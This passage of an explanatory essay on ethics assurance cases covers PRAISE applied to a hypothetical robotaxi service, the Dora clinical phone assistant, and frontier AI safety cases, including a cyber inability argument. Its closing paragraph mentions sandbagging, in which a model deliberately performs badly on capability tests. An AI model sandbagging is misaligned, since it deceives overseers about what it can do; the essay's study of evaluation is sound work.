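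In the harm module, the team follows the same steps for hazards. These include crashes, anxiety, filming by the taxis' cameras, lost work for taxi drivers and exploitation in the supply chain. Bias is another hazard, because the software may be worse at spotting some of the city's inhabitants if it was trained on pictures of people unlike them.

The autonomy module covers people close to the system, such as passengers, other road users and residents. The taxis should not pressure or deceive them, and people should be able to stop or avoid a taxi that malfunctions. The taxis' decisions should also be based on reasons these people would endorse. A woman travelling alone at night, for instance, might not want her taxi to pick up a drunken stag party.

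People should also be able to give informed consent or opt out. Pedestrians can't sign a consent form each time they cross the road, so Porter and colleagues would let a trustworthy regulator consent for them. This is practical, but it isn't much like consent, because a pedestrian who disagrees with the regulator can opt out only by staying away from that part of the city.

Transparency covers both the machine and the people who made decisions about it. A taxi might warn a remote operator that bad weather is degrading its sensors and that it will stop unless a person takes over. An auditor might need to know why engineers left certain images out of the training data. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation, Porter and colleagues say the information should be true, relevant, clear and neither too much nor too little.

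The team records its findings on benefits, residual risks and autonomy in three tables, which it then uses in the justice module. The table below combines all three. Most entries follow Porter and colleagues' examples, and the rest are invented.

| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Cheaper and easier travel | Crashes, anxiety, loss of privacy | Little say over who shares the taxi |
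| Pedestrians | Fewer collisions | Collisions the taxis fail to avoid; filming | No practical way to opt out |
| Residents | Cleaner air | A longer trip to reach affordable transport | Pressure to change daily habits |
| Workers | Jobs building and running the taxis | Taxi drivers lose work | Taxi drivers have no say in the change |
| Operator | Income from fares | Lawsuits, damage to its reputation | None |

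### People who bear risk without benefit

The justice module starts with a search for unfair combinations of roles. Porter and colleagues adapt this idea from *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018), which sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. A driver who speeds to get home early has all three roles, while the child he might hit is only exposed to the risk.

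Porter and colleagues rule out three situations: a group bears risk without any benefit, a group that benefits only slightly goes uncompensated, or a person who bears risk has their autonomy unduly limited. If the team can't prevent all three by changing the taxis or the way the city uses them, the service should not go ahead.

The service clearly fails this test for taxi drivers, but the table nearly hides the failure because it puts them in the same row as engineers and mechanics. That row lists a benefit the drivers don't receive. A team that wanted to pass could choose groups that hide the people who don't benefit. Giving the drivers their own row would expose the problem, and Porter and colleagues suggest retraining them or finding them other work.

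Porter and colleagues adapt Hansson's roles by replacing the decision-maker with people whose autonomy is at stake. The decision-maker's role is useful because a team that kept it would have to consider whether the operator has too much power over other people's safety. The operator chooses how cautiously the taxis drive and earns the fares, but bears none of the physical risk. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander make a similar point about manufacturers, which would become responsible for minute-by-minute driving decisions without being exposed to the danger.

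The team next checks that the service won't entrench existing inequalities, for example because wheelchair users can't get into the taxis. Finally, the team and the affected people, or representatives they trust, discuss the whole distribution. They go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, which the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They propose changes until everyone can endorse the result without an unpalatable compromise. The residents might accept the taxis if the council agrees to publish air-quality measurements and reconsider the service if pollution exceeds an agreed level.

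### The argument in three premises

Without the diagrams, the core of the argument is short:

1. Using a system is ethically acceptable if no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.
2. No affected stakeholder could reasonably reject that decision if the benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are equitably distributed.
3. In this robotaxi service, they are equitably distributed.

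It follows that using the service is ethically acceptable. The logic is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one premise.

The standard of reasonable rejection comes from contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of right and wrong. The test is whether a person in a given position would have a good enough reason to object, considering how the alternatives would burden others. This doesn't depend on whether anyone actually objects, since a rival taxi firm may object for bad reasons and someone with a serious grievance may never hear about the plan.

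Scanlon's theory compares these reasons one person at a time. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort. The killing would be wrong because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his. Likewise, an operator can't justify ruining one resident's life by adding up the minutes that a million passengers save. This makes the theory attractive as a method for protecting people who are easily outvoted.

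The same feature leaves out harm that falls on nobody in particular. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualism accepts only personal reasons for rejecting a principle. Dirty air counts because residents breathe it. But if a new charging depot destroys a wetland that nobody visits or depends on, it is hard to say who has a personal reason to object. The team would record the loss, because Porter and colleagues include environmental damage in the harm module. But the loss might not affect the verdict, because they define "acceptable" only in terms of stakeholders' objections.

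The verdict also depends on who is on the list. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should include the people who mine the minerals or label the training images, and future generations who will live with the environmental effects. They warn that leaving people out to keep the work manageable could become "wilful myopia", but they don't settle how far the list should extend.

### Can a fair distribution still be wrong?

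Suppose every taxi films the streets and sends the police a permanent record of where people go. Everyone loses the same amount of privacy and benefits equally from a slight reduction in crime. Although the distribution is equal, any of them could reasonably object to being tracked.

Porter and colleagues can reply that the justice module deals only with risks and limits on autonomy that the team has already found tolerable, so the team should have rejected the tracking earlier. This saves the premise about fair distribution, but the argument now depends heavily on what counts as tolerable. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled the thresholds for lost privacy, psychological harm or limits on autonomy. A team that considers the tracking tolerable can therefore pass it to the justice module, where it will look fair.

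It would be safer to start with a list of things that no distribution can excuse. Menon and Alexander do something like this by assuming that the developers comply with the UK's Human Rights Act. Compensation can't replace such a list. In Endörfer's example, a man does wrong when he points a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger once, even if he pays in full for any injury.

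A pedestrian could object to the taxis, however evenly they spread their risks, if better night buses would take people to nearly the same places with less danger. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. None of the five modules requires the team to compare the taxis with the buses. Adding that comparison would be fairly easy and might change more decisions than all the diagrams do.

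### A pedestrian killed by a safer service

In a hypothetical city of a million people, human drivers kill about ten people a year. Robotaxis would replace many of these drivers and reduce deaths to six a year. Everyone's annual risk of being killed would fall from ten to six in a million. In the first year, a robotaxi fails to recognise a woman crossing the road and kills her. Could she reasonably have rejected the service?

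If we judge her complaint before the event, or *ex ante*, the answer is no, because the service reduced her own chance of being killed. The philosopher Johann Frick defended this approach in 2015 with a case that Rüger retells. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. A second vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die.

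Rüger supposes that life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is worth 10 and death 0. The riskier vaccine is then worth an average of 9.99 to each child, and the other is worth 8. Anyone deciding for a single child would choose the riskier vaccine. Frick argues that the same choice is right for a million children, because we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child. The robotaxi operator could tell the dead woman's family much the same thing.

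If we judge complaints after the event, or *ex post*, the woman's complaint counts in full. She lost her life, while most passengers gained only convenience. The operator didn't know whom the taxis would kill, but with six deaths expected, it could be more than 99% sure they would kill somebody.

Even so, she might not have been able to reject the service, because banning it would have cost about ten lives instead of six. Endörfer, who defends judging complaints after the event, thinks the larger number can break the tie when both sides face equally serious harm. Not all contractualists accept tie-breakers, but those who do would allow this service, so the two approaches agree in this case, though for different reasons.

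Frick's and Endörfer's approaches give different answers when the taxis save time but not lives. Suppose the taxis raise everyone's risk of death from ten in a million to fifteen, and save each passenger a quarter of an hour per trip. Before the event, an extra risk of five in a million seems worth accepting for a benefit that passengers are certain to get, so Frick's approach would probably permit the taxis. After the event, about five more people in every million have died, and no passenger's saved time compares with the loss of a life, so Endörfer's approach would forbid them.

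Critics think that judging after the event forbids far too much. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles which avoid adding up people's gains and losses would rule out all action if we applied them to everyday risks. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) adds that judging beforehand is also a problem, because it makes it unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Endörfer accepts some of the strictness, suggesting that perhaps we shouldn't set speed limits that are almost certain to lead to deaths. For a robotaxi operator, that would mean slower taxis.

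Judging risks beforehand also gives strange results about compensation. In one of Endörfer's examples, everyone under a flight path has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by a piece of falling aircraft, and a farmer loses his arm. Paying everyone 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to each person who is hurt, so someone who looks only at people's prospects beforehand has no reason to prefer paying the injured. But it would be callous to tell the farmer that he has already had his 50 cents. Porter and colleagues want compensation for pedestrians who gain very little from the taxis, but they don't say whether it should be paid in advance or after an injury. A robotaxi company might find it cheaper to give everyone a discount voucher, but an injured pedestrian would need a compensation fund.

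Another problem is that the answer can depend on how little the operator knows. In Rüger's example, a villain will either kill the one hostage who stands in a weak glass box or slightly disfigure the 25 others, who stand in strong ones. If you can see who is in the weak box, then under contractualism you should save her life. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being the one who dies. Each then has better prospects if the villain kills whoever is in the weak box, so under Frick's approach you should let him. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that right.

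The robotaxis could raise the same problem. Suppose their sensors are bad at recognising people in wheelchairs, and one of the six deaths expected each year is among the city's 10,000 wheelchair users. Wheelchair users then face an annual risk of one in 10,000, ten times what it was with human drivers. If nobody tests for this, they appear to share everyone else's lower risk and the service looks better for everyone, so the operator would have an incentive not to test.

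Frick has a partial answer. He excuses ignorance only when finding out would cost more than we can fairly expect people to spend. Testing the sensors with wheelchair users would be cheap compared with buying a fleet of taxis, so the operator would have no excuse. Another answer, from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to weigh complaints by people's objective risk rather than the risk as it appears to the decision-maker.

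Porter and colleagues do not discuss whether the team should judge complaints before or after the event. Their tables record how likely each harm is, which suggests judging beforehand. A company could follow the template and find the faster but deadlier taxis either acceptable or unacceptable, so it should have to say which approach it used.

### Who weighs the table?

The premise that this service is fair depends partly on evidence, and total death counts can mislead. Menon and Alexander cite an estimate that introducing driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are much safer, would prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years. They object that this total doesn't show who would die instead. If a change saves four car passengers a year but kills one more pedestrian, total deaths fall by three, but pedestrians are worse off.

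Even with perfect figures, the team would have to compare a passenger's saved time with a pedestrian's injury, a resident's cleaner air and a driver's job. Converting everything into money would let the team add these up, but it would favour the rich, because a lawyer late for a meeting can pay more to save ten minutes than a cleaner can pay to avoid a longer walk.

Porter and colleagues offer no formula. They admit that suitable measures don't yet exist for many of these effects, but say the team can record its uncertainty in the tables and take it into account. They insist that PRAISE should support people's judgement, and that nobody should automate it or treat it as a checklist. Relying on judgement avoids the false precision of Canada's questionnaire, but two panels could reach opposite verdicts from the same table, and the method gives no way to tell which is wrong.

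The choice of judges therefore matters. Porter and colleagues worry that companies with the loudest voices and the most money will dominate the discussion. Rawls's solution was to imagine choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that real participants can do this, and the owner of a taxi company would probably struggle to set aside his interest in the business. They prefer that participants aim for a result they could justify to one another. The most vulnerable groups should be well represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, should keep the discussion on track.

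This helps only if the ethicist is independent, and the template doesn't specify who should choose or pay the ethicist. A deeper difficulty is that if every participant has to be satisfied, one stubborn taxi driver can block the service. If not, somebody has to decide whether he is being unreasonable, and the operator will be tempted to make that decision itself. The manager of Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot thought that the welfare recipients' council, which opposed the project, was too emotional. An official in that position could easily have called the council's objection unreasonable and completed the argument without it. Publishing each group's strongest objection in its own words, next to the team's answer, would be a modest safeguard.

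Luke Munn has called ethical principles meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply that they define their terms, that the justice module makes trade-offs explicit, and that regulators are starting to use principles of this kind. The first two replies are reasonable, although "tolerable" still needs a definition. The third is mostly a hope, because a company that finds PRAISE inconvenient can choose not to use it.

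### Two other ways to build the argument

Catherine Menon, who worked on EHAZOP, and Rob Alexander had earlier proposed a more limited kind of ethics assurance case for driverless vehicles. They start from the fact that several designs can all reduce the total risk as far as is reasonably practicable while exposing different people to it. More sensitive sensors miss fewer pedestrians, for instance, but they also make a car brake for objects that aren't there, which can cause a collision. Menon and Alexander describe ten "risk profiles", or policies about which risks to reduce first. These are five of them:

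| Risk profile | What the developers put first | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Common accidents, even if minor | Make the car drive more steadily, and accept that it will occasionally fail to identify an object |
| Severity | Accidents that kill many people | Make the sensors more sensitive, and accept more needless braking |
| Exposure | Harm to a particular group | Give priority to detecting and avoiding children |
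| Fairness in improvement | An equal reduction in every risk | Make everyone safer by about the same amount |
| Fairness in outcome | A similar level for every risk | Protect pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists first |

The two kinds of fairness can require different car designs. Suppose passengers have a two-in-a-million risk of death and an equally large group of pedestrians has a six-in-a-million risk. A design chosen for fairness in improvement might reduce these risks to one and five in a million. A design chosen for fairness in outcome might leave the passengers' risk at two and reduce the pedestrians' to four. Both designs save the same number of lives, so a safety engineer considering only the total would have no reason to prefer either.

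To write the case, developers state their ethical aims, choose matching risk profiles and turn these into technical requirements. They then show that the car meets the requirements, and watch for later behaviour that conflicts with the aims. Menon and Alexander don't prescribe the aims, which can be as selfish as wanting to avoid bad publicity. But the developers must show that the result fits the law and ethical norms where people will use the car, and Menon and Alexander expect selfish aims to be hard to defend at this point.

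A finished case of this kind mainly shows that the car follows its developers' policy and makes that policy public, so people can at least object if the taxis put passengers before pedestrians. PRAISE sets a higher standard, because the operator must also show that the pedestrians have no good reason to object. However, Porter and colleagues do not describe how to carry out the analysis at each stage, while an engineer can use a risk profile to work out what to change. A robotaxi company could sensibly use both, first settling on a fair distribution with PRAISE and then using a risk profile to turn it into requirements for the sensors.

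Christopher Burr and David Leslie have proposed a version that gives affected people a larger role. In PRAISE, the principles and the argument's structure are fixed in advance, and affected people help fill it in and check it, which may lead to changes in the template. Porter and colleagues contrast this with more participatory approaches, in which affected people help design the argument itself. Residents might decide, for example, what respect for autonomy means in their own city. Older residents could insist on being able to book a taxi without a smartphone, a claim the York template doesn't contain.

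A fixed template does make two companies' arguments easier to compare, and it stops a group from dropping a principle that nobody in the room cares about. A participatory argument depends more on who attends, and people who work nights may not attend. It also takes up participants' time, which they may resent if the operator has already bought the taxis.

Porter and colleagues' robotaxi service is hypothetical, so nobody knows whether residents would find the template useful. They suggest looking for evidence that teams can complete it, that it reveals problems other methods miss, and that it leads to fairer designs. In the longer term, they would also count it as a success if people welcomed and adopted systems assessed with PRAISE more readily than others. Unlike the first three, that last test is a poor one, because plenty of people welcome a cheap taxi without considering the driver it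 replaced. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page reports a trial on a real system, Dora, a telephone assistant for patients.

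## Dora, a telephone assistant for patients: an ethics assurance case in practice

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes the first attempt to apply PRAISE to a working product. This requires finding the facts that the argument needs, which Porter and colleagues could invent for their robotaxi. The product was Dora, a voice assistant from the British company Ufonia that makes routine clinical phone calls for NHS hospitals.

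### What Dora does

Dora phones patients a few weeks after a cataract operation and asks about redness, pain, poor vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the view). Patients answer aloud and need no app. Hospital staff book the calls and send patients' details to Ufonia, which checks the quality of the calls and returns the results. For some types of call, a clinician reviews every result and arranges to speak to patients who may have a problem. By 2023, 12 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had commissioned Dora.

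Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* that Dora at that time sorted each answer into a predefined category, such as "red eye", and followed rules to choose what to say next, rather than composing its own sentences. In the Dutch version they tested, Dora asked again if it was unsure of an answer, and flagged the patient for review if it still lacked information.

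The main accuracy study compared Dora's recommendations with those of an ophthalmologist who didn't know Dora's results. Dora flagged 94% of the patients the ophthalmologist thought needed review (its sensitivity) and cleared 86% of the others (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 patients needed review, Dora would miss six of them and flag 126 people unnecessarily. Because the study was small, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from two to 15.

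Another study looked at 1,015 consecutive calls in ordinary use. Patients completed 742 of them, and 445 of those patients (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. The result shows how much work Dora saved, but not whether all 445 patients had healthy eyes.

Wanten and colleagues later checked this in the Netherlands by having doctors examine 98 patients within a day of Dora's four-week call. Dora missed four who needed a change in their care. Three had no symptoms, and doctors found their inflammation only with a microscope, so a human caller would probably have missed them too. The fourth had a problem in the other eye. Dora may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a phone call but a poor one for an eye examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* (2026), a review, concludes that the 94% and 86% figures support further clinical evaluation but don't justify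 replacing all ordinary visits.

### Four workshops

Kaas and colleagues worked through the PRAISE modules in four workshops, using the template to structure their discussions. They held a workshop on transparency before the final one on justice, and used it to look for unstated assumptions and for evidence to support their earlier claims. One assumption was that patients' health would improve because Dora asks everyone the same questions.

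| Group | Main benefits | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Convenient, consistent calls and no travel costs | Missed symptoms, biased software, leaked data, trouble expressing themselves |
| Clinicians | Fewer repetitive calls, more time for skilled work | Burnout from seeing only difficult cases, less practice for trainees, legal liability |
| Hospitals | Lower costs, more capacity | Unnecessary referrals, problems connecting IT systems, complaints |
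| Ufonia | Profit and reputation | Lawsuits, financial losses, bad publicity |

The team had data for some of these entries. In a survey of 170 patients with an average age of 76, 56% gave Dora 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. An economic analysis found that 92 follow-ups with Dora cost about £2,550 less than 97 ordinary ones. For physical risks to patients, Ufonia had completed an FMEA, which examines how each step could fail, and hospitals had to meet NHS safety standards.

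The entries for clinicians were based mostly on discussion. Dora might reduce burnout by taking over dull calls, or increase it by leaving clinicians with only difficult patients. Which happens probably depends on whether a hospital uses the time saved for training or for more appointments. A hospital would learn more from surveying clinicians before and after introducing Dora than from holding another workshop.

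The team also had to settle most questions about autonomy through discussion. It decided that Dora does not deceive patients but does nudge them to some extent, because people change how they speak to it. Nudging may have affected two patients' answers in the later Dutch study. They told Dora that they had new floaters, but it failed to register the answer and asked again. Both then said no, and Dora recorded that they had none. They may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

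Patients consent to Dora only in the sense that they take the call and stay on the line. Kaas and colleagues point out that NHS patients can often opt out of a service but not opt in, so Dora might not restrict them unduly. But a normal restriction can still be unfair, and the team left open what would count as undue.

Some patients can't use Dora, including those who don't speak English and those with cognitive impairments. They may still benefit indirectly, because Dora frees up clinicians' time. At one site, the average wait for a follow-up fell from six weeks towards a target of three to four. But Kaas and colleagues worried that these patients might receive worse care than others, or feel that they did, and suggested offering them a call from a person or a number to ring with concerns.

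### The person nearest the machine

The team was most surprised by how little anyone had examined the risks to frontline clinicians. Ufonia and the hospitals had thought much more about the risks to patients and to their own organisations.

Suppose Dora misses a serious symptom, a doctor accepts its report, and the patient loses her sight. The hospital may ask why the doctor didn't notice. But the doctor probably had no say in whether the hospital used Dora, and little chance to step in once Dora had the list of patients. Dora can call 80 people at once, so if each call took ten minutes, listening to all of them would take more than 13 hours. The law on liability is unclear, so the doctor could also get into trouble for overruling Dora when it was right.

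The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

Under PRAISE's rules on unfair combinations of roles, no group may bear risk without benefit. Kaas and colleagues found no clear violation, assuming that their earlier analysis was correct and that the limits on autonomy were acceptable. But they had also found it uncertain whether clinicians would benefit, and this uncertainty affects the whole argument. If a hospital fills the time saved with difficult cases and leaves the question of blame unsettled, its clinicians could bear risk without benefit, and Dora would fail the test there. It would be more accurate to conclude that Dora passes only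 in hospitals that share the gains with their clinicians.

The team proposed that hospitals clarify who is responsible, support their clinicians and give them opportunities to develop their skills. They also suggested that hospitals and Ufonia press for clearer laws. These are sensible ideas, but Kaas and colleagues don't report that any hospital adopted them.

### An unfinished case

Three of the six co-authors worked for Ufonia, so they had an interest in Dora looking acceptable. The other three worked at the University of York, and two of them, Zoe Porter and Ibrahim Habli, had helped to devise PRAISE, so they had an interest in the method looking useful. The team's finding about clinicians is more credible because it is inconvenient for a company that sells to hospitals. Their judgement that PRAISE brought out issues others might have overlooked is weaker evidence, since no other team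 assessed Dora with a different method.

Kaas and colleagues call their results interim. They planned more workshops with patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers, technical staff and regulators, and left environmental damage for later. They also wanted to compare Dora's safety with that of calls made by people.

No completed ethics case for Dora appears to have been published. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024), to which Kaas, Porter and Habli contributed, works through two other examples, a tool for predicting high blood pressure and a program for analysing heart images. Aftab's York thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (2025), includes a detailed case study of a conversational agent used in NHS hospitals, but its abstract doesn't name the agent, and the thesis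 is about safety rather than ethical acceptability. The University of York has also published advice for clinicians, based on a study of six AI tools that support medical decisions, which may help with the question of blame but doesn't replace the missing workshops on Dora.

### A new Dora

Ufonia has been rebuilding Dora around large language models, but the change is only partial. In July 2026, *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reported that Dora's English calls for the NHS still followed fixed rules. A language model will conduct the conversations in a planned trial in ten languages at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* (Hazel, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reported that trials of a language-model version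 were already under way in North America.

In the version for Moorfields, fixed rules will still decide which patients to flag, but the language model will collect and summarise the answers. If a patient says that a curtain seems to be coming down over her eye, and the model summarises this as blurred vision, the rules will run correctly but on the wrong symptom. The older Dora had a limited set of sentences, so Wanten and colleagues could check the Dutch translation of every one, which is impossible for a model that writes new sentences during the call.

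This leaves the 2023 argument in mixed condition:

| Claim in 2023 | After the redesign | Evidence now needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dora finds patients who need review | Unproven, because the 94% and 86% describe the older system | A comparison with clinicians on real calls |
| Patients find it convenient | Probably still true, since they only have to answer the phone | A new survey in each language |
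| Dora does not deceive patients | Less certain, because it sounds more human | Interviews about what patients thought they were talking to |
| Patients who don't speak English lose out | May improve | Trial results for each language |
| Clinicians may take the blame | Still true, and possibly more serious | Written rules on responsibility, and records of how clinicians review calls |

Hazel and colleagues compared calls by earlier and later versions of Dora. When an earlier version asked patients how they were, patients typically paused for a second or more and said "good". Some patients thanked a later version for asking, and one asked how Dora was. Ufonia had changed the voice, response time, language model and prompts together, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. Hazel and colleagues also chose their extracts as illustrations and didn't count responses. Politeness towards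 a machine doesn't prove deception, but the team's 2023 conclusion that Dora deceives nobody was about a system that patients treated more like a form to fill in.

The multilingual version could correct one of the injustices that Kaas and colleagues identified. Sevgi and colleagues played a recorded Turkish call to seven Turkish-speaking adults with limited English. The participants were open to using Dora for routine checks, partly because they could discuss their health without relatives or interpreters. They wanted the caller to prove it was genuine, for example by giving their hospital number, and they wanted a clinician to handle anything complicated. The 2023 workshops lacked this kind of patient involvement, but the participants in this study only heard a recording and discussed the design of the calls, not the whole ethics argument.

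### What the new tests cover

*MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ufonia and York test clinical language models before patients speak to them. AI developers, a clinician and a safety practitioner drew up 40 hazardous scenarios using a keyword-driven method related to FMEA. One language model simulates the patient, and another judges whether the assistant did anything hazardous.

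Lim and colleagues tested the judge on 240 artificial conversations, 160 of which contained hazards inserted by a language model. Ten clinicians, who each assessed 24 conversations, caught 95% of the hazardous ones, and the best AI judge caught 99.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe conversations. This is strong evidence that the judge can recognise hazards on the list, but it doesn't show how often Dora causes them with real patients, or whether the list is complete.

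AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026), based on a talk by Jared Joselowitz of Ufonia, describes a hazard that text-based tests can miss. A patient interrupts Dora halfway through safety advice, and a weaker model answers the new question without finishing the advice. Joselowitz accepts that simulation is not enough. After simulation, Ufonia moves to user testing, then trials with real patients supervised by clinicians, and then monitored use.

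He also reports about 200,000 calls across 20 UK hospitals, as well as contracts to reach a million patients within two years. The older system probably made most of those calls, so the total is weak evidence that the new one is safe.

MATRIX mainly strengthens the argument about physical risks to patients, which was already the strongest part of the case in 2023. Simulated patients can't show whether a real doctor is burning out or taking the blame for someone else's mistake.

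Making Dora safer for patients could even create more work for clinicians. Ufonia uses software to improve Dora's prompts automatically, and Joselowitz recommends penalising a missed warning sign more heavily than a false alarm. That is right for patients, but in his example a false alarm only leads to a few extra questions for the patient. If the false alarm reaches the final report, a clinician also has to deal with it. In the Dutch study, Dora flagged 51 of 87 patients one week after surgery, and clinicians who phoned the same patients found only one who needed a change in care.

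A clinician who sees that many false alarms may start to skim the reports. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, from a programme run by the UK's medical device regulator, warns that people may also check a system less carefully once they are used to it being accurate, so human oversight may not work as a "fixed" safeguard. The new Dora still relies on clinicians to review its results, which may protect patients but also leaves the clinicians in the crumple zone, where they can be blamed for the system's mistakes.

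### Who should keep the argument up to date?

Ufonia's software usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to produce an improved prompt. No team can hold four workshops for every new prompt, and most changes wouldn't justify them. A practical solution would be to record, beside each claim, which changes would require rechecking it. For example, the team would recheck the claim about deception if the voice changed, and the claims about clinicians' workload if the share of patients flagged rose.

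Ufonia already does something similar for safety. According to Joselowitz, it links every call, dataset, prompt version and verdict from the judge to the relevant hazard. It could link the ethical claims to evidence in the same way, but it would need information that only hospitals have, such as how long clinicians spend on each report and whether trainees still get enough practice.

The NHS already divides responsibility for clinical safety in this way, with one standard for manufacturers of health software and another for the organisations that use it. An ethics case could do the same. Ufonia would report changes to Dora and retest what patients experience, while each hospital would check the effects on its staff and on patients who can't use the service. Someone independent of both should decide whether the argument still holds, since Ufonia wants to sell Dora and the hospital wants to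 save money. At Moorfields, even the trial will not be fully independent. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations* (2025) names Aisling Higham and Ernest Lim as joint chief investigators, and both were among the 2023 case study's co-authors from Ufonia.

PRAISE is voluntary, so a hospital that wants these updates would have to put them in its contract. Thompson and Tallon, in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, similarly advise that NHS contracts for AI tools that take notes during appointments should include rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the supplier updates the AI model. A hospital using Dora already agrees a written procedure with each clinical team before the calls begin. It could use that procedure to state who is accountable if Dora misses a symptom, without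 waiting for a new law.

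## Frontier AI models: safety cases for dangerous capabilities

Dora's assessors knew it would be used for routine calls to hospital patients. *Frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no such fixed use. The same model may draft a wedding speech and look for flaws in a bank's software. Researchers and developers have nevertheless tried to write safety cases for these models, mostly about whether a model could help to cause a catastrophe.

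### Why developers turned to safety cases

By 2024, leading developers were testing new models for dangerous abilities, but a test score alone doesn't show that a model is safe to release. If a model fails 38 of 40 hacking exercises, someone still has to explain whether the exercises resemble real attacks, whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether two successes are too many. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers were already relying on arguments about such questions without spelling them out. A written safety case would let people see exactly where they disagree.

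The idea spread quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute set up a research agenda on them.

But a safety case covers a system in a particular context. For the pill robot, that context was a one-storey flat with one resident and no pets. The context in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is widespread deployment, which rules out almost nothing because many users interact with the system in an open-ended way.

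*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes other difficulties. AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it, whereas engineers design an aircraft to a specification. A supplier may also update its model without notice, so a company that has built a product on that model is no longer using the system it assessed.

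One way around the missing context is to argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If it can't help anyone break into a power station's computers, it doesn't much matter who is asking or why. Goemans and colleagues distinguish this *inability argument* from the *control argument* that safeguards stop the model from doing harm, and the *trustworthiness argument* that the model could do harm but will consistently behave well.

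### The cyber inability argument, step by step

Goemans and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK institute. They wrote their template for a hypothetical model, so it contains no real test results. The template uses Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a simpler notation than GSN, to break one broad claim into claims that a developer can test.

| Step | What the developer claims | What else has to be true |
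|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Somebody has already decided how much risk is acceptable |
| Types of attack | Neither familiar nor novel attacks pose an unacceptable risk | The developer would notice novel attacks and respond in time |
| Risk model | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacks on critical infrastructure | The risk models cover the easiest ways to do harm |
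| Proxy tasks | The model can't lift a non-expert over a set threshold in exercises on finding and exploiting flaws | The exercises predict real ability, and the threshold is in the right place |
| Test set-up | This holds in each way of running the test | The set-ups match how attackers would use the model |
| Test result | The scores were below the threshold | The testers got the model to do its best |

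A *risk model* combines an attacker, a method and a target. A non-expert attacker might be a data analyst who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity, with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. An apprentice has one to three years' professional experience. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, assuming that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

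That theory is doubtful because a beginner may be unable to tell the model's good advice from its bad advice, while an expert can discard the bad and save weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the template measures increases in skill but not in volume. A fraudster who goes from sending 20 convincing emails a day to 20,000 can defraud far more people without becoming more skilled.

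*Proxy tasks* stand in for the real attack, which nobody can try out on a working power station. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. These are easy to mark, because the model either finds the text or doesn't. To set the threshold, the developer ideally runs an experiment with people. Suppose non-experts using only internet search solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 35%. The claim holds if non-experts solve 15% with the model's help, but fails if they solve 40%. Volunteers may be less determined than criminals, so the experiment could underestimate what the model makes possible.

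A low score may also mean that the testers did a poor job. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training they give the model until further effort makes little difference. The paper also considers *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

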